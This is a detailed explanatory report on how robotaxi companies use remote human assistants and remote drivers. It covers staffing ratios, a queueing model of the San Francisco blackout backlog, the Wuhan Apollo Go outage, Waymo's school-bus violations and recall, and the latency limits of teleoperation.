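Companies differ more in how they manage fatigue. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora, whose trucks run day and night, uses 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other breaks, three or four days in a row. Bainbridge's finding that people can watch an uneventful display for only about half an hour doesn't directly apply to assistants who respond to requests, because they don't have to watch the road between requests. They still have to make good judgements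 late in a 12-hour night shift, and Aurora's letter includes no figures on how well they do.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. By Waymo's account, the auditors spent several days at one facility observing training and daily operations, examined cybersecurity, and assessed whether the work was remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. Aurora, a member, says it led the consortium's effort to define remote assistance, so the industry largely wrote the standard that the auditors applied.

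The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has proper procedures and that staff were following them when the auditors visited. Waymo doesn't report that the audit tested how often assistants answer correctly, how often cars reject a bad answer or how long cars wait when hundreds ask at once. A company can pass such an audit and still give a car the wrong answer, as happened in Austin the following January. *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* quotes a critic who complained that there is no "ongoing independent oversight" of whether Waymo's practice matches its claims.

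### What do 70 assistants for 3,000 cars tell us?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best-known staffing figure. In February, about 70 assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

Futurism put the ratio at roughly one assistant for every 41 cars, though 3,000 cars divided by 70 assistants is closer to 43. It took the ratio as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control nearly all the time. Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the ratio "hard data" against the idea that the cars are remote-controlled.

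Seventy people can't remotely steer a thousand cars at once, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much help the cars need.

The fleet of 3,000 includes cars that are charging or parked. It drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour averaged over day and night. If moving cars average 15 to 20 mph, about 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or about 17 to 23 for each assistant on duty.

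Waymo hasn't disclosed the total size of its remote assistance workforce, but keeping 70 desks occupied around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that would require nearly 300 people, before allowing for holidays and training.

The biggest gap is that the ratio contains no information about how often the cars ask or how long an answer takes. The average number of busy assistants is:

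busy assistants = requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose that 1,500 cars are on the road and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. If each car asks for help once an hour, an average of 12.5 assistants are busy at any moment. At five requests an hour, the average rises to 62.5. A company with 70 assistants on duty could handle either rate, though cars would have to wait more often at the higher one. Two fleets with the same ratio of assistants to cars can therefore differ fivefold in how much help they need.

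A company also has to plan for hours when its cars ask for help more often. If those 1,500 cars each ask ten times in an hour, they make 15,000 requests, but 70 assistants working without a pause can answer only 8,400. The other 6,600 would go unanswered in that hour unless the cars resolved them themselves. The number of cars one assistant can handle therefore depends on how often they ask. On these figures, it is at most 120 if each car asks once an hour and 12 if each asks ten times.

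Lawmakers have tried to set a ratio of remote operators to cars. Human Progress says that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars, and later relaxed this. The California Legislature considered an amendment to Senate Bill 1246 that changed a proposed ratio for driverless passenger cars from one operator for every three cars to one for every five. At the latter ratio, Waymo would have needed 300 people on duty for 1,500 cars in February, over four times as many as it had.

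Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called such requirements arbitrary and objected that the bill applied the same rules to remote assistants and remote drivers. The second objection is fair, since one car fully occupies a remote driver. A fixed ratio also doesn't let a company employ fewer assistants if its cars ask for help less often. Its advantage is that it forces the company to pay for spare staff, who seem like a waste of money until many cars need help at once.

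The analysis for the bill's July 1 hearing no longer lists a ratio and instead describes a duty to have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the version that became law in September requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions, starting in July 2028.

Waymo has grown since February, and *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that it provided more than half a million rides a week in November. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of the assistants on duty, so outsiders can't tell whether their number has grown as quickly.

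### How often do the cars get help?

Senator Markey asked all seven companies how often their staff intervene, and none would say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It said requests per mile had fallen materially as its software improved, but not by how much. Aurora said the frequency varies. May Mobility also treated its figures as confidential, and said companies don't count interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

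May Mobility has a point about counting remote assistance. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers, so counting requests would exaggerate how much help they get. But counting only answers would miss the times when an assistant had started looking at the scene and the car moved on before getting a reply.

California's regulators use another measure, the "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. But Waymo told the utilities commission that unless an expert reviews the stop, its records can't always show whether the car needed the help it got. These difficulties don't justify publishing nothing, since a company can give several counts and explain what each includes.

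Some California figures have become public since the letters. Hubbard counted 161,824 assists in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four for every hundred rides, or 73 an hour. If each assist took a full minute, just over one assistant would be busy on average. California provides most of Waymo's rides, yet the company already had about 70 people on duty in February.

Several explanations are possible. The count may leave out cabin checks and requests the cars resolved themselves. The Event Response Team may spend an hour on a collision that counts as a single assist. Waymo also needs spare staff for busy periods and enough holders of each certificate at every hour. Whatever the mix of causes, the California count is probably a poor measure of the total number of requests the cars send.

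Such numbers can mislead, as an older figure for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car and that they helped every 2.5 to five miles. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites this report but gives the distance as two to five kilometres. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and that they resolved many of these sessions before the person had looked.

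If the 4% figure is right, 100 cars on the road would have kept four assistants busy on average. Most of the 150 workers for those cars must have been doing other jobs, such as cleaning, charging and repairs. The figure of 1.5 workers per car can't be compared with Waymo's 70 assistants, because Waymo's number leaves out those other jobs.

The intervention rates are also hard to compare. In February, Waymo's cars drove about ten miles per ride, including miles without a passenger. If that also held in California in the third quarter, an assist happened about every 260 miles, which looks at least 50 times better than Cruise's rate. Some of the difference is probably real progress, but Vogt's description suggests that Cruise counted many sessions that the cars resolved alone, and the California count may not include those.

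Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to its cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

This is good evidence of progress with obstacles, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall. Suppose Motional had 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same and obstacles fell to 6% of the total, there would now be about 11 interactions. If the total stayed at 100, six would be about obstacles and 94 about other things, up from ten. Motional's percentages fit both cases. They could also reflect a change in where the cars drive, since a quiet suburb and a casino entrance raise different questions.

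The senator also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the details as confidential. Aurora replied only that its assistants don't operate the trucks, which doesn't answer the question, because the senator had expressly included advice.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks this reticence is a mistake. He told Fortune that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limitations. Companies obviously worry that a large number would make headlines before anyone read the explanation, as Cruise's did.

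### What does an assistant do after a crash?

Remote staff have more to do after a collision than before one. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of January 23, 2026. A Waymo car had just dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queued on the other side of the road and crossed quickly from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car braked but hit her.

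She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

An exchange with an assistant would have been far too slow to prevent the impact. Afterwards, though, a person could do things the car would do badly or not at all, such as telling an emergency dispatcher what had happened. Waymo's Event Response Team also talks to the police and any passenger, collects data for regulators and arranges towing.

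Moving the car was the more delicate decision. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision, but this one first stopped in the lane, and the NTSB hasn't yet explained why it waited there for directions. Waiting has an advantage because a car that moves after hitting someone can injure them further. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. If the cameras show the ground close to the car, an assistant can check that the person is clear of the wheels before the car moves.

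## What happens when the human answer is late or wrong?

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars there. It designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they often did this without trouble. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

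At some junctions, though, cars requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests that a backlog formed. According to Waymo, this delayed some answers and left some cars stopped at junctions.

### The blackout in San Francisco

Chinmay Jain, who directs Waymo's work on driving behaviour, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had few problems early in the outage. The delays grew in the evening, as more cars came to more dark junctions. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from the hearing that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, the length that California's regulators count. Waymo had earlier refused to disclose the number, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded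 the company for refusing.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each averaged about two long stops. A hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation where the outage began. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold, according to a city spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Beta Tested*. Mayor Daniel Lurie then contacted Waymo's executives himself and got through almost immediately.

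Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This made the problem worse, because callers who could have told Waymo which car was blocking an ambulance also had to wait.

Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. She said they moved many cars, though the SFCTA summary confirms only two removals by first responders. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, says the cars ultimately finished their trips and returned to their depots, but it doesn't mention the retrievals.

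### How a queue forms so quickly

A model with invented numbers shows why a service can run smoothly for months and then jam within minutes. Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants, and each answer takes an assistant 20 seconds. Together, the assistants can give at most 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5 answers a second. Each car drives for a while, asks a question, waits for the answer, and then repeats the cycle.

If a car drives for ten minutes between questions and each answer takes 20 seconds, its full cycle lasts 620 seconds. The fleet of 800 cars then sends about 1.3 questions a second, which keeps about 26 assistants busy. The other 44 are free, so there is almost no queue.

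Now the traffic lights go out, and each car needs help after two minutes of driving. Without a queue, the cycle would last 140 seconds and the fleet would ask 5.7 questions a second, far more than the assistants can answer. Cars therefore queue, and since a queueing car asks no new questions, the cycle lengthens until the fleet asks only as often as the assistants answer:

800 cars ÷ 3.5 answers a second = 229 seconds

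Of these 229 seconds, the car spends 120 driving and 20 getting its answer. It spends the remaining 89 in the queue.

| Driving time between questions | Assistants busy | Time in the queue | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26 of 70 | Almost none | 26 |
| 5 minutes | 50 of 70 | Almost none | 50 |
| 2 minutes | All 70 | 89 seconds | 380 |
| 1 minute | All 70 | 149 seconds | 590 |

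If cars drive for more than about three and a half minutes between questions, a company would see hardly any delay and might conclude that it had plenty of staff. Once the interval drops below that, each second less between questions adds a second to the wait in the queue.

On an ordinary day, cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked lorry. In the ten-minute case, the number of busy assistants would usually stay within about ten of the average of 26, and would practically never reach 70 by chance. That calculation doesn't hold in a blackout, because one cause makes every car ask at once. Heavy smoke, a flood or a faulty software update could have the same effect.

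A robotaxi that stops in a junction to wait for an answer can also create more questions, because other cars have to go round it and a second robotaxi may need help to do so. The rule for when a car should ask weighs the value of an answer against the delay. This rule also gives a different result in a blackout, because each new question makes every car behind it in the queue for answers wait longer. A calculation that counts only the car's own delay leaves out those longer waits.

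However, the model doesn't match what happened that evening very well. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed one 20-second answer, 70 assistants could have given all the answers in 33 minutes. Something else must have contributed to the backlog. Answers at a jammed junction may have taken minutes, or cars may have sent several requests each. Waymo's figure of about 70 assistants also dates from early 2026 and covers all its cities, and some of those assistants may not have had the right certificate. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, which would show what caused the backlog.

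In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that companies in this industry often manage requests poorly when there are too many, and argues that this can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three are in a line, answering the last one first doesn't help, because it can't move until the other two have gone. Software that treats each car separately will make this mistake, while a person looking at a map of the whole street would probably start at the front.

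### What would have shortened the wait?

In the two-minute example, doubling the staff to 140, halving the number of questions, or taking about half the cars off the road would each nearly remove the queue.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to human assistants. It announced an update that gives the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is quick and cheap compared with keeping another 70 people on duty for a rare emergency. Whether it is also safe depends on how often an assistant's answer had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. If assistants almost always replied that the car could go, the update removes a useless delay, but if they sometimes noticed a cyclist or a police officer that the car had missed, it also removes some protection.

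Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety engineer, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Its staff told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

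A company can stop accepting new rides but finish trips already under way, since a passenger put out on a dark street may have no other way home. In the model, every car that leaves the road shortens the queue for the rest. The company has to decide early, because once hundreds of cars are stuck, clearing them requires the same assistants, and the crews who retrieve cars by hand have to drive through the same traffic jam.

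Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. His argument is strong, because an update for power cuts addresses only one cause of trouble for many cars at once. Within a minute, an earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block streets with rubble and cut mobile connections.

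At the hearing, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted the company to be able to bring in many more workers during emergencies.

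A single car can cause serious trouble even without a surge in requests. On the weekend before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The officer was next to the car, unlike anyone in a remote assistance centre.

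### When the car can't reach anyone

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China. At least 100 cars were involved, according to a police account in Firstpost. Some stopped in the lanes of the city's ring roads, where other drivers rear-ended them. Police reported no injuries.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and customer service didn't answer his calls (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news item, reports that another passenger pressed the emergency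 button several times, but the system hung up on him and he had to call customer service more than 20 times.

Other passengers had less trouble. One read on the screen that help would come in five minutes, waited ten, and then pressed the emergency button. The passenger reached someone within seconds, then got out and walked.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers, and that the driving software hadn't failed. A July retrospective, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered the cars' minimal risk response, which stopped them where they were. Baidu had still not published the cause or its remedy by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

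If that explanation is right, hiring more assistants would have made no difference in Wuhan, because nobody could have answered the cars' questions. In San Francisco, the questions at least reached a queue. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and only lacked an instruction to do so.

Zhu said that cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside. An industry insider cited by FintecDaily was more forgiving, saying the cars had probably run a safety check and stopped deliberately as a precaution. If a car's cameras, brakes and planner all work, a lost connection is little reason to stop in a fast lane when there is an exit 300 metres ahead, though stopping is better than driving on with a serious fault.

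Smith has argued for four years that SAE should add a minimum standard to its definition of the minimal risk condition. He would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. A car that just pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably Level 3, because its design relies on a person to get it out of trouble. By that standard, the blackout raises doubts about the level Waymo gives its cars.

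In response, Baidu suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan, and the Chinese government stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses after Baidu Apollo Go*. Authorisations resumed by late July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. Apollo Go returned in August to a few outlying districts of Wuhan, where the roads are quieter than in the centre. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a poor connection or failed remote assistance by itself.

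### Wrong answers and school buses

The cars in San Francisco and Wuhan stood still for too long. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car was correctly stopped until a person's answer led it to move.

By then, Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, at first because of a fault in their software. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it recalls a product. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road, overriding the rule that protects children getting on and off.

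The first known case happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 after media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. When Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on December 10, they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

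By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo on November 24, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request, and that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the stops.

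School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had risen to 24 by the middle of January. One of the new cases was the January 12 incident, in which the car stopped and sent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. A remote assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past.

The car had stopped by itself and stayed put, which the recalled software had often failed to do. So the update may have worked that morning, and the error seems to have come from the person who was supposed to make the car safer. That person's answer is harder to understand because it was daylight and the weather was clear.

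According to the NTSB's preliminary account, five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant answered. Someone who saw them go by might have assumed that the bus had finished loading. This is only a guess, since the NTSB hasn't explained the answer or determined a probable cause. Koopman expected its full investigation to take 12 to 24 months.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations identified in its first investigation happened after Waymo finished updating the cars' software. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many happened after the update. They also can't tell how many of those involved an answer from a remote assistant.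 If many did, another software update aimed only at the car's own judgement would fix only part of the problem.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone noticing the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record the cars passing them, while the reports from Atlanta came from people who happened to be watching.

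Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Waymo maintained that its cars had been better than human drivers from the start. People break these rules too, as the five drivers in Austin did, but the main difference is how often the mistake is repeated. Only about 2% of the drivers Austin's cameras catch do it again, according to Koopman, while Waymo's software made similar mistakes in one car after another until the company changed it.

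### Can a car reject a bad answer?

Motor1's *My Waymo Is Being Driven By Someone Real* quotes Waymo as saying that its system "can decide to use or reject" its assistants' advice. The other companies make similar claims. Nobody outside these companies appears to have tested how well their cars reject bad advice, and the companies haven't published how the check works. The analysis below therefore covers what such a check could do, and its numbers are invented.

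The car can check a proposed path against what its sensors detect, but it has much less information with which to check an answer about what a scene means. To reject the answer about the bus, it would have had to rely on its own answer to the question it had just sent to a person.

It could still weigh the two opinions. Let a be the probability the car gives to the signals being active, and e the chance that an assistant gets the answer wrong, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

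a × e ÷ (a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e))

Suppose assistants are wrong 2% of the time. If the car was 60% sure that the signals were active, a "No" lowers that to 3%. If it was 95% sure, a "No" still leaves about a 28% chance that they are active, and passing would be reckless. The car can catch some wrong answers only if it combines the answer with its own estimate instead of replacing the estimate, and even then mostly when it was fairly confident before asking.

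The Austin car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, though it presumably had a good view of them as it approached. Its software may have replaced its own estimate with the assistant's answer, or its estimate may have been very uncertain and it gave the answer reasonable weight. In either case, the car's check on that answer failed on the sort of question where a person's mistake matters most.

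Waymo stressed in its recall report that cars passing a school bus could still detect people and avoid collisions as usual. This helps, but a child can step out from behind a bus too late for anyone to react, which is why the law makes drivers wait. At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly, so it would hit a child who appears 6 metres ahead. The Waymo car in Santa Monica braked but still hit a girl outside her school eleven days later.

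A developer could treat the two possible answers differently, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait behind a bus that has finished loading. It would make sense for the car to accept a "Yes" at once but to pass the bus only if the probability of active signals is below, say, 1%. For the car that estimated this probability at 60%, one "No" lowers it to 3%, so the car would keep waiting and ask a second assistant. Another "No" would lower it to about 0.06%. This works only if the second assistant doesn't know the first answer and isn't misled by the same thing, such as a camera angle that hides the stop arms.

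Second opinions also take up staff time. In the queueing model, if every question needed two answers, the assistants could handle only 1.75 questions a second. Cars that drove for five minutes between questions hardly queued when one answer was enough, but each would wait nearly two minutes if two were needed. A company would do better to keep second opinions for the few questions where a wrong answer is dangerous.

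A check can also be too strict. One of Smith's guesses about the blackout was that assistants might have sent sensible advice that the cars refused. Waymo's own explanation mentions only the backlog, so there is no evidence that this happened. But a car that is more willing to overrule people will sometimes overrule someone who is right. For example, the assistant may see a police officer waving the car across the centre line when the car can detect only that the line is solid.

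### When pulling over is the mistake

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 is the best argument against having a car always get out of the way without waiting for anyone, which the other San Francisco incident and the one in Wuhan might seem to support. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then began an automatic pull-over and dragged her about 20 feet.

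No assistant gave this car a bad answer. Pulling over is usually a good idea after a minor collision, since it clears the lane and protects the passengers from other traffic. But here the car also needed to know whether anyone was underneath it before it moved.

This would have been an excellent time to ask a person and wait. The car was already stationary, so a 30-second delay would have done little harm, while moving did enormous harm. Even a person might not have been able to see her on the car's cameras, in which case the car should have stayed put until someone at the scene could look. After the collision in Santa Monica, the Waymo car stayed where it was until an assistant directed it to the kerb.

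A single default can't cover all of these cases. A car that loses its connection on a ring road should normally use its own sensors to reach a safer place, because other drivers may run into it. If it has just hit a person, it should normally stay still, because its own movement is now the greater danger. The developer has to write that distinction into the software beforehand, and the car has to recognise which situation it is in.

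California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit to operate without a human driver after allegations that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

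## When can a person drive or stop the car from a distance?

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car in real time. By contrast, when the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus, the automated driving system (ADS) still did the steering and braking. A service company may want remote driving when a car is blocking a street and doesn't act on any suggestion, since otherwise somebody has to travel to the car and move it.

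### Pictures out, commands back

Cameras on the car film the road, and a computer compresses the video and sends it over a mobile network to the remote driver's screens. She turns a steering wheel and presses pedals at her desk. Her movements are sent back as commands, motors in the car carry them out, and she sees the result in the video. She is therefore working at Michon's operational layer, where fractions of a second matter.

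Delay therefore matters much more for remote driving than for advice. If an assistant's suggestion to pass a skip on the left arrives half a second late, the stationary car sets off that much later, and the ADS still checks the gap. But when a remote driver's steering is delayed by the same amount, the car keeps going in the old direction in the meantime. The driver may think she hasn't steered enough, turn the wheel further, and then have to undo both movements.

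*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured the delays in driving a Kia Soul remotely over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. The video took 202 milliseconds on average to get from the camera lens to the remote screen, and sometimes more than 300. Sending a command and getting the car's acknowledgement back took only 47 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from the video. The video delay plus half the command's round trip is about 225 milliseconds, not counting the remote driver's reaction time. In that time the car travels 1.25 metres at 20 km/h and a little over 3 metres at 50 km/h.

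The steering was usually responsive, but the combined delay from the network and the steering mechanism could reach 750 milliseconds. Testouri and colleagues judged the system safe only below 20 km/h. They based this on the delays rather than on a trial with a group of drivers, and their video readings were accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. They used a fairly standard video stream and an ordinary phone as the car's modem, so a purpose-built system would probably be safe at higher speeds.

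Remote drivers cope more easily with a steady delay than a changing one, according to earlier research that *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reviews. A driver can learn to brake a little early if the video is always 200 milliseconds old, but not if it is 150 milliseconds old at one junction and 300 at the next.

The link can also fail completely, so the car needs a way to stop without the remote driver. If it waits half a second before treating the link as dead and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in under 6 metres from 10 mph but needs about 49 metres from 35 mph. Nobody is steering over that distance unless the car can steer itself, which is a strong reason for a low speed cap.

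### How far Tesla and Waymo let their staff go

Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its remote staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the car then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, it said direct control starts only from a standstill. The car checks the connection and its own condition before it accepts commands. Staff can try milder options first, including a "nudge" that moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla calls direct control a last resort that avoids waiting for a first responder or one of its own field staff. It didn't tell the senator what the car does if the connection drops while staff are driving.

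Waymo built a tool for one situation, when a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A member of its Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

With fixed steering angles, nobody makes continuous corrections, so a late picture can't cause the over-steering described above. The low speed also reduces how far the car moves during the delay. If the delay is 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 2 mph moves 27 centimetres during a round trip, compared with 1.3 metres at Tesla's cap. But the car can't weave around debris on the shoulder, and it takes 22 seconds to cover 20 metres while traffic passes at full speed.

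Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving. This tool comes close to it, because a person decides that a car should move when its software has left it stationary. But that person has far less control over the movement than their counterpart at Tesla.

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told the senator that their staff cannot drive the vehicles remotely. May Mobility's remote assistants have no access to the systems that control steering and braking.

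### Apollo Go and Vay

Baidu uses remote driving as the backup for its robotaxis. When an Apollo Go car needs assistance, a remote driver in the company's Wuhan support centre handles it, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. The idea dates to at least 2020, when Baidu showed robotaxis running without safety drivers at its annual conference. Electronic Design's *Autonomous Driving Demo Uses Just a 5G Remote Backup Driver* described a service that let people access the cars over 5G in an emergency or when the software couldn't handle a situation.

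Baidu added in a press release on PR Newswire (2020) that these remote drivers had each trained for over 1,000 hours without an accident. It also said that one person could look after several cars, because the cars would rarely need help. Nobody can steer two cars at once, so this works only if the cars don't need help at the same time. Regulators were more cautious in early permits. Che, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Beijing had licensed Baidu to test five cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and with five safety drivers able to control them remotely.

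Most of this detail comes from Baidu's own publicity and dates from before Apollo Go was a large service. It is good evidence that Baidu built the system, but not of how often or how fast its staff now drive cars remotely. Even less is clear about other Chinese services. Waymo told the senator that "other U.S. and Chinese companies" use remote driving, but did not name them.

Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot*, a page about its current vehicle, lists backup 5G connections and a six-layer strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition. The backup connections matter because a remote driver depends on the network even more than an assistant does. If a lost connection caused the outage in Wuhan, as seems likely, the remote drivers lost contact with those cars too.

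Vay, a Berlin company, has gone furthest with remote driving at ordinary street speeds. It rents out cars by the minute. As Popular Science's *What is teledriving?* explains, a remote driver brings the car to the customer, who drives it herself, and after the rental a remote driver takes it to the next customer. Vay says that in February 2023 it became the first company to drive a car with nobody inside on a European public road, according to DW. Its main service is now in Las Vegas, where it had 175 cars by May 2026, according to 105.7 Maxima's *Vay grows remote driving rental fleet to 175 cars in Las Vegas* (2026).

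Hoodline's *Remote drivers invade downtown as Vay supercharges Vegas fleet* (2026) reports a total of more than 60,000 rides. It also reports that Vay's system supports Kodiak's driverless trucks in West Texas and eastern New Mexico, where people step in at low speed or in especially complicated situations. Remote driving is therefore a backup to an ADS for the trucks, as at Baidu, but the normal way to move the rental cars when they are empty.

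### What is hard about driving from a screen?

The best field evidence comes from Vay's training drives in Las Vegas. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) followed 25 trainee remote drivers over 14,292 km between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees drove in daylight and dry weather on streets with limits of up to 35 mph, with a safety driver in every car. Each trainee had three screens, a headset that played the street noise, and lines on the video showing the car's path and an extra metre of clearance on either side.

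The safety drivers stepped in 183 times, or about once every 78 km, because of something the remote driver did or failed to do. The most common reasons included braking late for signs and reacting late to other road users. In 104 cases the mistake would have been fairly mild, such as failing to stop at a stop sign or making another driver adjust. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car. Interventions fell sharply over a trainee's first 400 km, then levelled off.

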